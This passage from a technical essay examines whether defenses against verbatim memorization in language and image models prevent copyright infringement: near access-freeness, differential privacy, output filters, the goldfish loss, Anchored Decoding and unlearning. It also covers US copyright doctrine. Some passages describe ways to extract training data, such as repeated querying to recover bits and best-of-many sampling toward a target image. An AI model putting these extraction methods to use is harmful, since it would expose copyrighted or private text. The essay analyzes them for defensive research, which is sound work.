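Unlike differential privacy, the condition limits only what a model outputs, so a model could store its entire training data in its weights and still satisfy it. The developer also chooses the safe models, and *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a weakness. A company with more resources could train safe models that better resemble its product and so claim a smaller k. Someone also has to decide whether the protected unit is a chapter, a novel or the whole *Harry Potter* series.

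### Splitting the data in two

A separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues make do with two. They split the data into halves and train one model on each. If every work appears in only one half, then one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as its safe model. For any output y, the combined model uses the smaller of the two probabilities:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

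Z(x) is the sum of these smaller probabilities over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The combined model makes no output more than 1/Z(x) times as probable as either of the two models does, so it meets the condition with k = log₂(1/Z(x)). This k is 0 if the two models agree completely and 1 if half of their probability overlaps.

Suppose only the first half contains Varga's memoir. Given the start of a passage, the first model continues it word for word with probability 0.9, and the second does so with probability one in a billion. Both divide the rest of their probability among other texts in the same proportions:

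| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | After dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memoir's passage | 0.9 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| All other text | 0.1 | Almost 1 | 0.1 | Almost 1 |

The combined model produces the passage once in 100 million attempts, ten times as often as the safe model does. This corresponds to a k of about 3.3.

The method should also suppress a sentence that joins a phrase found only in the first half to a phrase found only in the second. Each model would assign a low probability to one of the two phrases, and therefore to the whole sentence. This works only if the phrases are hard to guess, which short phrases often aren't.

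No computer can add up probabilities over every possible text, so developers need a shortcut. They can train a third model on all the data and draw an output from it. If the third model gives that output more than 2ᵏ times the probability that at least one of the safe models gives it, the software discards the output and draws another.

Vyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. They added many copies of two extra pictures, which together made up about 2 percent of the data, and a model trained on all the data often reproduced them. With a threshold of 500 bits, the software discarded 3.5 percent of the outputs, and none of 2,000 remaining pictures was a copy. Even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the limit on the probability of an exact copy is extremely low, because they estimate that a model that has never seen a particular picture produces it exactly with a probability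 of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. That estimate doesn't cover pictures that are merely similar. The researchers also put all copies of each picture in the same half of the data, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both halves contain copies.

For text, combining the two models one token at a time is easier, but Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* why this gives weak protection. Each step ignores which model has been responsible for the text so far, so the output can begin a passage that one model has memorized and continue reproducing it. Their method, CP-Fuse, corrects for this by giving less weight to the model that assigns the text so far a higher probability.

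In a test of CP-Fuse, a method for combining language models, two copies of Llama 2 were each fine-tuned on 3,000 amateur stories, with 50 passes through the stories to make the models memorize them. In the worst 5 percent of cases, each model alone copied an average of more than 1,100 characters in a row, while the combined model copied about 25. But CP-Fuse has no formal guarantee.

### When both halves contain the work

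Now suppose several reviews quote the passage from Varga's memoir, and each half contains at least one of them. Both models give the passage a probability of 0.9, so the smaller of the two probabilities is also 0.9. If the models also agree on everything else, Z is 1 and the combined model repeats the passage nine times out of ten.

Its k is 0, the best possible score. But k measures only how closely the two models agree, and their agreement is evidence of safety only if one of them was trained without the text. Here both models were trained on text from the memoir, so the guarantee does not protect it.

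The same thing would happen with Snoopy. Any split of a large picture collection would leave drawings of him in both parts, so both models would learn to draw him and the combined model would draw him too. Vyas and colleagues treat a single artwork as the unit to protect because copyright doesn't cover an artist's style. They are right about style, but copyright can protect a character who recurs in thousands of drawings.

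Vyas and colleagues offer an extension for repeated works. If no work appears in more than m items, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each. At least one part will lack any given work, and the combined model takes the smallest probability that any of these models assigns. This is practical when m is 2 or 3. But the heavily repeated passages that Shilov and colleagues studied in SlimPajama had about 4,000 close versions each. Splitting that collection into 4,001 parts would leave about 157 million tokens for each model, far too few to train a good one.

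Another remedy is to group related items, for example by author, and keep each group in one half. Quotations make this difficult. An essay that quotes a novel in the first half and a poem in the second doesn't belong in either half unless the developer moves the novel or the poem. Enough such essays would link most of the collection into a single group. Chen and colleagues consider it impossible to isolate everything that derives from a work, because so many excerpts, quotes and pieces of fan fiction are online.

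Even small, tidy datasets can break the rule. Before one of their experiments with computer code, Abad and colleagues had to delete the explanatory comments in the programs because the same text recurred across samples. They also measured the effect of overlap by putting some of the amateur stories in both halves on purpose:

| Share of stories in both halves | Longest exact match, in characters |
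|---|---|
| 0% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 30.2 |
| 33% | 47.7 |
| 66% | 747.6 |

These are averages over the worst 5 percent of cases in the worst of three runs. The jump at 66 percent fits the memoir example, but the low figures above it are puzzling. With a 10 percent overlap, the two halves share about 300 of the 3,000 stories. If the combined model repeated shared stories, they would fill the worst 5 percent, and the average should already be in the hundreds. CP-Fuse may therefore handle some overlap better than the theory suggests, though Abad and colleagues warn that the longest copies could still be long verbatim passages.

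Researchers still use near access-freeness. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by measuring a model's distance from one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

### Meeting the condition and copying anyway

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can be near access-free and still copy a work that appears only once, so scattered copies are not the only problem.

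In the first memoir example, the combined model rarely produced the passage because the first model left a tenth of its probability for other text. If it had left only one part in a million, the combined model would have produced the passage about once in 1,000 attempts. If it had left nothing, the smaller of the two models' probabilities would be zero for every other text, and dividing by Z would raise the passage's probability from one in a billion to 1.

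Cohen, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke, constructs a model that does this. It stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and returns the work whenever a prompt matches the description. A user who asked for rhyming advice about getting on in life might receive the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k vary with the prompt. A model not trained on the book would have almost no chance of producing it word for word, so k for this prompt would be too large for the formula to set a useful limit.

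A fixed limit on k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. In Cohen's second construction, the safe model outputs random bits, so it can't have copied anything. If k is 8, the safe model produces any given string of 8 bits with probability 1/256, so a model that always produces that string stays within the allowed factor of 2⁸. Such a model can answer the prompt "1" with the first 8 bits of its training data, "2" with the next 8, and so on until the user has all of the data.

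Even a k below 1 allows a slight bias toward the correct bit. At k = 0.1, the model can output the correct bit 53.6 percent of the time. A user who asks 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly get the bit right.

No single answer in this attack contains a recognizable piece of anyone's work. The user makes the copy by putting the answers together, and a limit on single answers can't prevent that. Differential privacy does better here because it limits what the whole model reveals about a record, however many questions a user asks.

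Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence of the weakness, from an attack on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. The attacker requests many pictures and keeps the one closest to a chosen target. This raised the chance of a copy from 0.40 to 13.64 percent when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 percent with specially optimized prompts. However, the researchers had changed the filter to accept a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original guarantee doesn't directly apply to what they tested.

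### Copying in a clean room

Cohen proposes a different kind of guarantee, which protects users who take care not to copy. The idea comes from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product can give its engineers a description of what the original does without letting them see the original. Any similarity in what the engineers make in this "clean room" comes from independent creation.

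Applying this to a model means imagining that the developer removes every item derived from a particular work from the training data and retrains the model. A user of this clean-room model can send any number of prompts, edit and combine the answers, and may know the work from elsewhere. Cohen calls the user β-blameless if, whichever work the developer removes, the user's final product has at most a probability β of being substantially similar to that work or to any other copyrighted work missing from the data. Training provides clean-room protection if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work when using the real model.

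This definition avoids both earlier failures because it covers a whole series of prompts and allows the user to know a work's ideas. It also depends on the user's β, which nobody can measure, including the user. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion, mainly because people routinely avoid copying despite all the works they know.

Cohen then proves that differential privacy provides clean-room protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Here the unit of privacy is one item. If N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset draws on, the guarantee holds for any κ that satisfies

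κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Because the dataset is golden, removing everything that derives from one work removes at most one item. Differential privacy then limits the chance of copying that work to e^ε × β + δ. Summing this limit over N works and adding β for works outside the dataset gives the formula. When δ is negligible, the total is approximately e^ε × β × N.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with ε = 2 on a golden dataset that draws on 10,000 copyrighted works. Since e² is about 7.4, a user's chance of copying is at most about 74,000 × β. That limit is 1 in 13,500 for a user with a β of one in a billion, and 7.4 percent for a user with a β of one in a million.

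Cohen's own illustration uses ε = 5 and N = 200,000, but its rounded figures are too generous. Under the theorem, e⁵ × 200,000 is about 30 million:

| User | Acceptable risk (κ) | β in Cohen's illustration | β that the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King, writing a bestseller | One in a billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Someone writing a wedding toast | One in ten | 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

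With a β of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a limit of about 30, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The toast writer has to be roughly 300 times more careful than the illustration suggests, though this is still within the range Cohen thinks possible. King's target is hopeless, and δ alone could put it out of reach. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, N × δ is about 2 in 100,000, or 22,000 times the risk King is willing to accept.

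The theorem probably overstates the risk because it adds up the risk over all N works in the dataset, even though a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 100 of the 200,000 works were close enough in subject to matter, a β of about 7 in a million would be enough for the toast writer. Cohen suggests counting only the relevant works but doesn't prove a theorem for it.

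### One item per work

The golden condition rules out the situation in which recombination is best documented. Suppose the training data contains the three websites that misquote Varga's sentence. All three derive from her memoir, so the dataset isn't golden, even though none of them quotes the sentence correctly and the memoir itself is missing. A stage adaptation and a review with long quotations would violate the condition in the same way. A summary would also count as derived from the memoir if it borrowed protected expression, but probably not if it gave only the facts.

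Permission to use the items makes no difference. Cohen's example is the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road*. A golden dataset can include the cover or one parody of it, but not both, even if the developer has a license for each. It can include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Vyas and colleagues had used "golden dataset" to mean a collection of only uncopyrighted or properly licensed material. Cohen argues that this isn't enough, because a model can learn a protected work from licensed adaptations and then copy it without a license.

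Group privacy could extend the theorem to repeated works, but the guarantee would be much weaker. If three items derived from each of the 200,000 works, e⁵ would become e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Even ignoring δ, the toast writer would then need a β of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, thousands of times stricter than anything Cohen suggests a person can achieve. If only a few works appear more than once, the limit for each of the other works still holds.

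Building a golden dataset is harder than deduplication. Two parodies can derive from the same photograph even if they don't look much alike and the photograph isn't in the data. Someone with legal and artistic knowledge has to notice the connection. Cohen thinks this is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but not for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

Fine-tuning is therefore the more promising use, but the base model has already trained on a huge collection that is far from golden. Removing items from the fine-tuning data doesn't erase what the model memorized from that collection. If the base model tends to reproduce a novel, even a careful user might copy the novel in the clean room. That user wouldn't count as blameless, so the theorem wouldn't protect them.

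Cohen also proposes a policy that uses the condition to decide who should pay when copying happens. The provider would compensate the copyright owner if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and otherwise the user would. One advantage is that experts can examine a dataset, whereas nobody can examine a user's β. The policy would also give providers a reason to look for scattered copies. But the experts would need to find altered quotations and adaptations, which ordinary searches miss.

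### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Near access-freeness and differential privacy both test whether a model would behave much the same without a particular work. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) object to this approach because they think it forbids both too much and too little.

The guarantee forbids too much because copyright allows, and even encourages, authors to learn from earlier works. Anyone may use a book's facts and ideas, quote a little of it or write a parody that qualifies as fair use. The two-shard method can't distinguish these uses from copying. If a historical discovery appears in only one half of the data, the model trained on the other half will assign a low probability to any statement of it, and the combined model will suppress the discovery along with the author's sentences.

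Choosing the safe models more cleverly doesn't easily fix this. Even if a developer chose a safe model for a song that had learned enough about it to write lawful parodies, the final model would also have to stay close to the safe models for all other works. If one of those wasn't trained on the song, it would give the parody a very low probability, and the final model would have to do the same.

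The test forbids too little because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate this with Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Andy Warhol had permission to base one illustration on it but made 16 works. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright, even if the portraits themselves were lawful. The test would nonetheless count that model as safe because the photograph wasn't in its training data.

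They also point to the lawsuit over Google Books, which showed users short snippets of copyrighted books. The Authors Guild argued that people could collect enough snippets to reconstruct a text. The court rejected the argument, but only because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked some pages entirely. The user in Cohen's second construction assembles a dataset in much the way the Guild described.

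Cohen agrees with nearly all of this but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. Cohen doesn't want a formula to replace copyright law, and Vyas and colleagues probably don't either. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. These conditions may also block some lawful uses, which leaves room for improvement, but they fail if they let infringement through.

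This answers the first half of the objection well, as long as nobody uses the condition to decide who has infringed. It answers the second half less completely. The golden condition handles the Prince portraits correctly, because a dataset with two or more of them isn't golden. But to apply it, the developer has to know which works derive from which, and the mathematics doesn't help with that.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) makes a narrower legal objection to near access-freeness. A developer might argue in defense that the model would have produced much the same text without the plaintiff's work. Copyright law protects people who independently create the same thing. Judge Learned Hand wrote that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew, that person would be its author. But it is no defense that you would have copied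 the text from somewhere else. The paper's example is that you can't excuse copying an imaginary "Shmeats's Ode" by saying that you would otherwise have copied Keats's.

The objection is strongest when a work appears in pieces. Suppose a developer trains a supposedly safe model without Varga's memoir, and the model still produces her sentence because it learned it from the websites that misquote it. The developer can show that the memoir made little difference to the output, but the safe model's version isn't an independent creation. To make the comparison fair, the developer would also have to remove every duplicate and similar work, which Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann consider a substantial practical obstacle.

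Cohen concedes that if a model trained on a work produces something substantially similar to it, the defendant did have access to the work through the model, and that a comparison with a hypothetical safe model doesn't change this. Near access-freeness can therefore protect a developer only by making similar outputs less likely. It doesn't excuse an infringing output that a user has already received.

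## Output filters, training changes and unlearning

Most companies use simpler defenses than formal guarantees. According to *Obliviate* (2025), which proposes a new defense, they mainly filter copied text out of a model's answers and train the model not to produce it. Researchers have also changed how models learn, restricted how they choose each token, and tried to make trained models forget memorized text. These methods can reduce word-for-word copying, but there is little evidence of how well they work when a model recombines text from several sources.

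### Blocking exact matches

An exact-match filter compares a model's output with a stored collection of text and blocks any shared run above a minimum length. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced a strict version called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of 10 tokens from the training data. If so, the model has to pick another. Searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so the researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags an unlisted one. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes because it listed only runs that occurred at least ten times.

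MemFree worked as designed, but memorized text still got through. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the model sometimes produced a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", and then returned to the memorized passage. The outputs' average similarity to the originals stayed around 0.6, where 1 means identical text. Breaking up every 10-token run in a 50-token passage takes only five changes. Cooper and colleagues allow that many in a near-verbatim copy, so an output can pass the filter and still count as extraction.

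Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which at the time blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Even on ordinary prompts, Copilot's suggestions sometimes passed the filter because their capitalization or spacing differed from the public code. The models tested are now out of date, but a better model wouldn't remove the weakness because it comes from the exact-match rule.

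Developers still describe filters that look for close matches with known text. Microsoft offers one for song lyrics, articles, recipes and some web pages, and another for code from GitHub. The code filter's index stops at April 6, 2023, so the filter can't flag code added since then. GitHub checks Copilot's suggestions against public code and either discards a match or shows it with a reference to the source. Microsoft (2025) put such matches at less than one percent of Copilot's completions, but that figure includes only matches the tool detects, and the tool doesn't check completions the user has modified.

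Some filters rewrite text instead of blocking it. BloomScrub, the method in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), uses a Bloom filter to find long quotations from a list of copyrighted works, rewrites them, and repeats the two steps. Its guarantee covers only long verbatim quotations, so a rewritten passage may still follow the original closely.

How well a filter handles recombined text depends on which collection it searches. If it searches a list of protected works, it doesn't matter whether the model learned a text from one document or from fifty faulty copies. A filter with Ilse Varga's memoir on its list could catch her sentence even if the memoir was never in the training data. Its minimum match length would have to be no more than 114 characters, the length of the sentence.

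A filter that searches the training data can sometimes catch the sentence too. Each of the three websites has one word wrong, but together they contain every run of ten words in the correct version. MemFree would still miss the sentence because it ignores runs that occur fewer than ten times. When half the tokens in every copy are wrong, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues, the copies contain almost no long runs of correct text for a filter to list.

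Neither kind of filter will catch a sentence that joins a phrase from a novel to a phrase from a poem if both phrases are shorter than the minimum match length. Lowering the minimum to five words might catch it, but would also block a lot of ordinary English. A filter that compares wording can't detect an inference about Varga's kidneys, because no document states it.

### Leaving tokens out of training

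The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced, is meant to stop a model from learning a passage whole. Ordinary training makes every token of a text more probable. With the goldfish loss, the software skips about one token in k:

loss = −(1 / number of tokens not skipped) × sum of Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

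Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later tokens, but the model is never trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped one a probability of 0.95. Skipping one token in three lowers the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly from 77 percent to 1 percent, but lowers the chance for 16 tokens only from 98 to 75 percent. The method is therefore much less effective at preventing a model from reproducing short phrases, which it might join with others.

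Hans and colleagues decide whether to skip each token by applying a hash, a formula that always gives the same result for the same input, to the 13 tokens before it. Identical passages therefore have the same gaps wherever they occur. If the software chose new gaps at random each time a passage appeared, the model would eventually learn all of it.

In an extreme test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into the 20 billion tokens used to train a smaller model. With k at 3 or 4, the model's continuations were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never seen the passages.

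Benchmark scores hardly changed, but training takes longer. With k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

The goldfish loss also works on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports overlap scores above 0.95 for most test passages after an 8-billion-parameter model had seen them 128 times in ordinary training. With the goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4, even though it skipped only 2 percent of tokens. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss cut exact copying by models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text left out of the experiment's training. The largest model copied slightly more as training went on, probably because it had already learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during its original training.

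A goldfish model still learns a good deal from each passage. One membership inference attack identified more than 60 percent of the training passages while wrongly flagging only one unseen passage in a thousand. The model's benchmark scores also barely change, which suggests that it still learns facts, so the method probably does little to prevent inferences about people.

### How near-copies fill the gaps

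Changing one token can change the hash for each of the next 13 tokens, so two versions of a passage may have different gaps there. Suppose k is 4 and several versions of a 100-token passage differ enough for their gaps to be unrelated. Each version has about 25 gaps, but any two versions share only about 6, and any three share fewer than 2. Training on three versions would therefore teach the model almost the entire passage.

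Hans and colleagues warned of this weakness, and the developers of the Swiss open Apertus models later encountered it. They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using the goldfish loss and planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data up to 128 times (*Apertus*, 2025). On average, the models continued these passages no more accurately than passages they had never seen, with an overlap score of about 0.18.

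But 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from classic texts such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible, which also appear repeatedly in the web pages the models trained on, often with different line breaks. Apertus bases each decision to skip a token on the previous 50 tokens, so a single extra line break is enough to change which tokens it skips.

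These 22 passages are only 0.2 percent of the total. They probably occur far more than 128 times in the training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the copying comes from shifting gaps and how much from repetition. Still, a popular modern novel quoted on thousands of websites would create similar conditions.

Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing the text before hashing it. This would help with differences in spacing, but not in wording. If the hash were based on fewer tokens, each change in wording would affect fewer hashes, but the model could fail to learn common phrases. With a hash of seven tokens, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

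### Staying close to a permissively trained model

Anchored Decoding, which Jacqueline He and colleagues introduced in February 2026, leaves a model's training alone and changes how it picks each token. The software runs two models side by side. The "risky" one has trained on all kinds of text, and the "safe" one only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At every step, the software combines their predictions:

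combined probability ∝ (safe probability)ʷ × (risky probability)¹⁻ʷ

With w = 0 the software follows the risky model, and with w = 1 it follows the safe one. It chooses w to keep the result as close to the risky model as possible without exceeding a budget for divergence from the safe model. Unused budget from one token carries over to later ones. If the risky model assigns the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does, it may have memorized the prompt's source, so the software starts with a smaller budget. The smaller starting budget matters because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

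He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They report the share of the copying gap that it closes:

share closed = (risky model's score − combined score) / (risky model's score − safe model's score)

For example, if the risky model scored 40 on a measure of copying and the safe model scored 4, a score of 13 for the two combined would close 75 percent of the gap. That is the largest reduction He and colleagues claim in their summary of the results.

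The researchers then compared the usefulness of methods that closed at least 75 percent of the gap. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a small model called TinyComma as the safe one, 53 percent of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9 percent for TinyComma alone. MemFree closed that much of the gap with only one of six pairs of models, where 37 percent of the claims were correct, and instructing a model not to copy never did.

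Generating text with this pair took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the software has to work byte by byte, which took about 1.5 times as long and delayed the start of each answer by more than three seconds. Anchored Decoding can also suppress correct but obscure facts that only the risky model has learned.

The method satisfies a form of near access-freeness, but the limit is loose at useful settings. One setting that He and colleagues recommend allows a divergence from the safe model of 1.5 per token, or 75 over 50 tokens. If the safe model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 10⁻²¹, producing that passage every time results in a divergence of only about 48. The limit would allow this unless the software subtracts enough from the 75 to account for the prompt. The measured drop in copying is therefore better evidence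 of protection than the guarantee.

That drop also covers only some kinds of copying. All six measures compare the first 100 words of an output only with the novel's actual continuation. They could miss a passage copied from another chapter, or a sentence that joins short phrases from several books. They don't measure copied plots or characters either. In a separate small test that counted characters' names, He and colleagues found that Anchored Decoding balanced fluency against copied names better than the alternatives.

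In principle, the method could suppress text that the risky model rebuilt from altered copies, since it doesn't need to find a source. This would work only if the safe model hadn't learned the text too. As He and colleagues point out, openly licensed blog posts can quote protected books. Suppressing obscure facts might also protect someone like Varga, but the experiments didn't test inferences about private people.

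### Unlearning and the retrained model

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen text from a trained model without training a new one. They usually aim to match a model retrained from scratch without that text, but even a retrained model may still produce it. In the deletion experiment, retrained models completed 40 percent or more of the sequences whose exact copies the researchers had removed.

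Near-copies explain many of these completions, but a model can produce others without any copy. For example, Liu and colleagues show a model continuing a dictionary page about *Gyromitra infula*, a mushroom, by repeating the name from the prompt in stock phrases.

Successful unlearning is hard to define. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the text, a method can succeed even though the model still recites the text. Ensuring that the text never comes out may require suppressing things the model learned from other sources or can work out from general patterns.

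A model's recall of memorized text also depends on its general ability to predict language. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point. They repeatedly included certain new passages in one model's training data and left them out of its twin's. The twin could still predict about a quarter of the tokens in the passages the first model had memorized.

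To study the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal activity from the first model into its twin, one location at a time. This could make the twin produce at most the next one or two memorized tokens. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the twin used its own components, which had never trained on the passage. The memorized text was therefore spread over many parts of the model, with no single place from which to delete it, and relied on components the model also uses for ordinary language.

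Huang and colleagues also looked at passages that a larger Pythia model seemed to have memorized even though they were rare in its training data. Of these, 54 percent followed a template, 21 percent were variants of other text, and 17 percent continued a sequence or repetition. The remaining 8 percent were a very mild form of recombination, since they combined several common patterns in a way that the prompt specified.

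The researchers then tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model. The first two were gradient ascent, which trains the model to make a text less probable, and a method that fine-tunes only some of the model's parameters. After these two, the original prompts still recovered 22 percent of the passages in full, and slightly altered prompts raised this to 56 percent. The third method, which removed selected neurons, prevented more of this recovery, but the model often responded to altered prompts with repetitive nonsense.

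The increase from 22 to 56 percent probably overstates the weakness. The researchers tried about a thousand altered prompts for each passage and kept the best result, and some of those prompts included part of the text the model was supposed to have forgotten. The result still shows that testing only the original prompt can make unlearning look more complete than it is.

### Removing a source and preventing an output

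Suppose Varga asks a developer to remove her memoir. If the developer retrained the model without it, the model could still learn her sentence from the three websites. A filter could block the sentence, but the memoir would remain in the training data, and the model could still paraphrase it or reveal what it says about her health. The right remedy depends on whether she objects to the use of her book or to the model's outputs.

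The method in *Obliviate* adjusts a model's parameters to stop it from reproducing chosen texts in normal use, but doesn't try to remove every concept the model learned from them. Developers could use it to patch a released model after a copyright owner complains. They would still have to know which text to suppress, which is difficult if no one knows which works a model might combine.

An inferred fact may not appear in any text that could be removed or blocked. Removing the newsletter that reveals Varga's pseudonym would help only if no other document revealed it and the chatbot couldn't search the web. Training the model not to discuss private people's health could prevent the answer however the model reached it, but might also block harmless or useful answers.

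Researchers have tested these defenses mainly on text copied from a single known source, so most combinations in this table are untested:

| Defense | Text rebuilt from altered copies | Phrases joined from different works | Facts inferred about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Leaves many altered copies in place | Untested | Untested |
| Exact-match filter | Untested, but slightly altered outputs get through | Untested | Untested |
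| Goldfish loss | Failed for some texts with many versions | Untested | Untested |
| Anchored Decoding | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Unlearning | Untested, but retraining without exact copies often fails | Untested | Untested |
| Differential privacy | Weak guarantee when many records share a text | Untested, but strong guarantee if each phrase is in only one record | Untested, but strong guarantee if a necessary clue is in only one record |

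## When an output built from fragments infringes copyright

An output can pass every exact-match filter and still infringe copyright, because infringement does not require a word-for-word copy. A French translation of an English novel may share few words with it except the names, yet the translator needs the novelist's permission. Conversely, a text made entirely of borrowed phrases may not infringe any copyright, because it takes too little from any one work.

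### What a copyright owner has to prove

US courts ask whether the defendant actually copied from the work and, if so, whether the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. Judge Walker (1998) explained this test in *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*, a case about a quiz book on the television comedy *Seinfeld*.

Few defendants admit to copying, so copyright owners usually prove it indirectly. They show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that copying would explain, even if copyright doesn't cover those features. If two maps show the same nonexistent village, one mapmaker probably copied the other. For AI, a matched comparison with novels the model has never seen could serve the same purpose.

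To decide whether two works are substantially similar, a court considers how much the defendant took and whether it was expression rather than facts or ideas. A trivial (*de minimis*) amount is not enough, but there is no fixed word limit.

People can infringe copyright without knowing it, though their ignorance may reduce the damages. In 1976, a federal judge held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", while accepting that he hadn't done it deliberately. Someone who publishes a chatbot's story could likewise infringe the copyright in a novel they have never heard of, because they can have access to the novel through the model.

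Copying a work from a copy of it also counts as copying. In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the owners of Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* infringed the copyright in the short story it was based on by continuing to exploit the film after their rights to the story had run out. The film had its own copyright, but that didn't cover what Hitchcock had taken from the story. The same reasoning could apply to a model that learned Ilse Varga's sentence from the websites that misquote it.

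Copyright owners also control derivative works. The US Copyright Act defines these as works "based upon one or more preexisting works", and its examples include translations, dramatizations, abridgments and condensations. Most of these change the original's wording, some almost entirely.

### Three outputs about a lighthouse

Suppose *The Salt Ledger* is a 90,000-word novel. Its heroine, Agnes Thole, keeps the accounts of a lighthouse and notices that someone is still drawing the wages of a keeper who drowned years ago. She discovers that the keeper is alive and that he and her brother put out the lamp on stormy nights so they can loot the wrecks. Each chapter opens with a dry, slightly odd entry from her ledger.

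A user asks a chatbot to write something about the sea. Here are three possible results:

- **The one-novel collage** is a paragraph of 120 words, made entirely of ten 12-word phrases from *The Salt Ledger*.
- **The ten-novel collage** is the same length, but each phrase comes from a different novel by a different author.
- **The retelling** is a story of 3,000 words about a harbor clerk called Greta. It has no phrase of any length in common with *The Salt Ledger*, but it follows the same events and its characters closely resemble Agnes and her brother.

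All three would escape the usual 50-token extraction test.

### Ten phrases from one novel

The *Seinfeld* case is a useful precedent for the one-novel collage. *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* contained 643 trivia questions based on 84 episodes. Its author had taken notes while watching the show, so nobody disputed that she had copied from it, and the parties argued over whether she had taken too much.

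The publisher pointed out that each episode had its own copyright. Counted that way, the book averaged fewer than eight questions per episode. Walker counted all 643 together because the book was about the whole series, and concluded that they were easily enough.

Only 41 of the questions or answers contained dialogue from the show. Most of the questions tested invented details, such as Jerry putting a Pez dispenser on Elaine's leg during a piano recital. Walker treated these details as creative expression because the writers had made them up. A quiz about the actors' biographies or how many days it takes to film an episode would have tested real facts, which anyone may use.

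The defense also called the book a "totally random and scattered collection of questions". Walker agreed that readers who hadn't seen the show couldn't reconstruct an episode from it, but said this didn't matter. He relied on an earlier ruling that still photographs of a ballet can infringe the choreography even if nobody could restage the ballet from them. Cooper objects that researchers had to put a model's scattered matches in order. This is a good point about whether the model memorized a book, but disorder alone wouldn't defeat an infringement claim over the one-novel collage.

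The collage might not infringe because it copies so little. It takes 120 of the novel's 90,000 words, or 0.13 percent, whereas the quiz's 20 questions on one episode quoted between 3.6 and 5.6 percent of that episode, depending on which side counted. Walker also relied heavily on the quiz's total of 643 fragments, and the collage has only ten.

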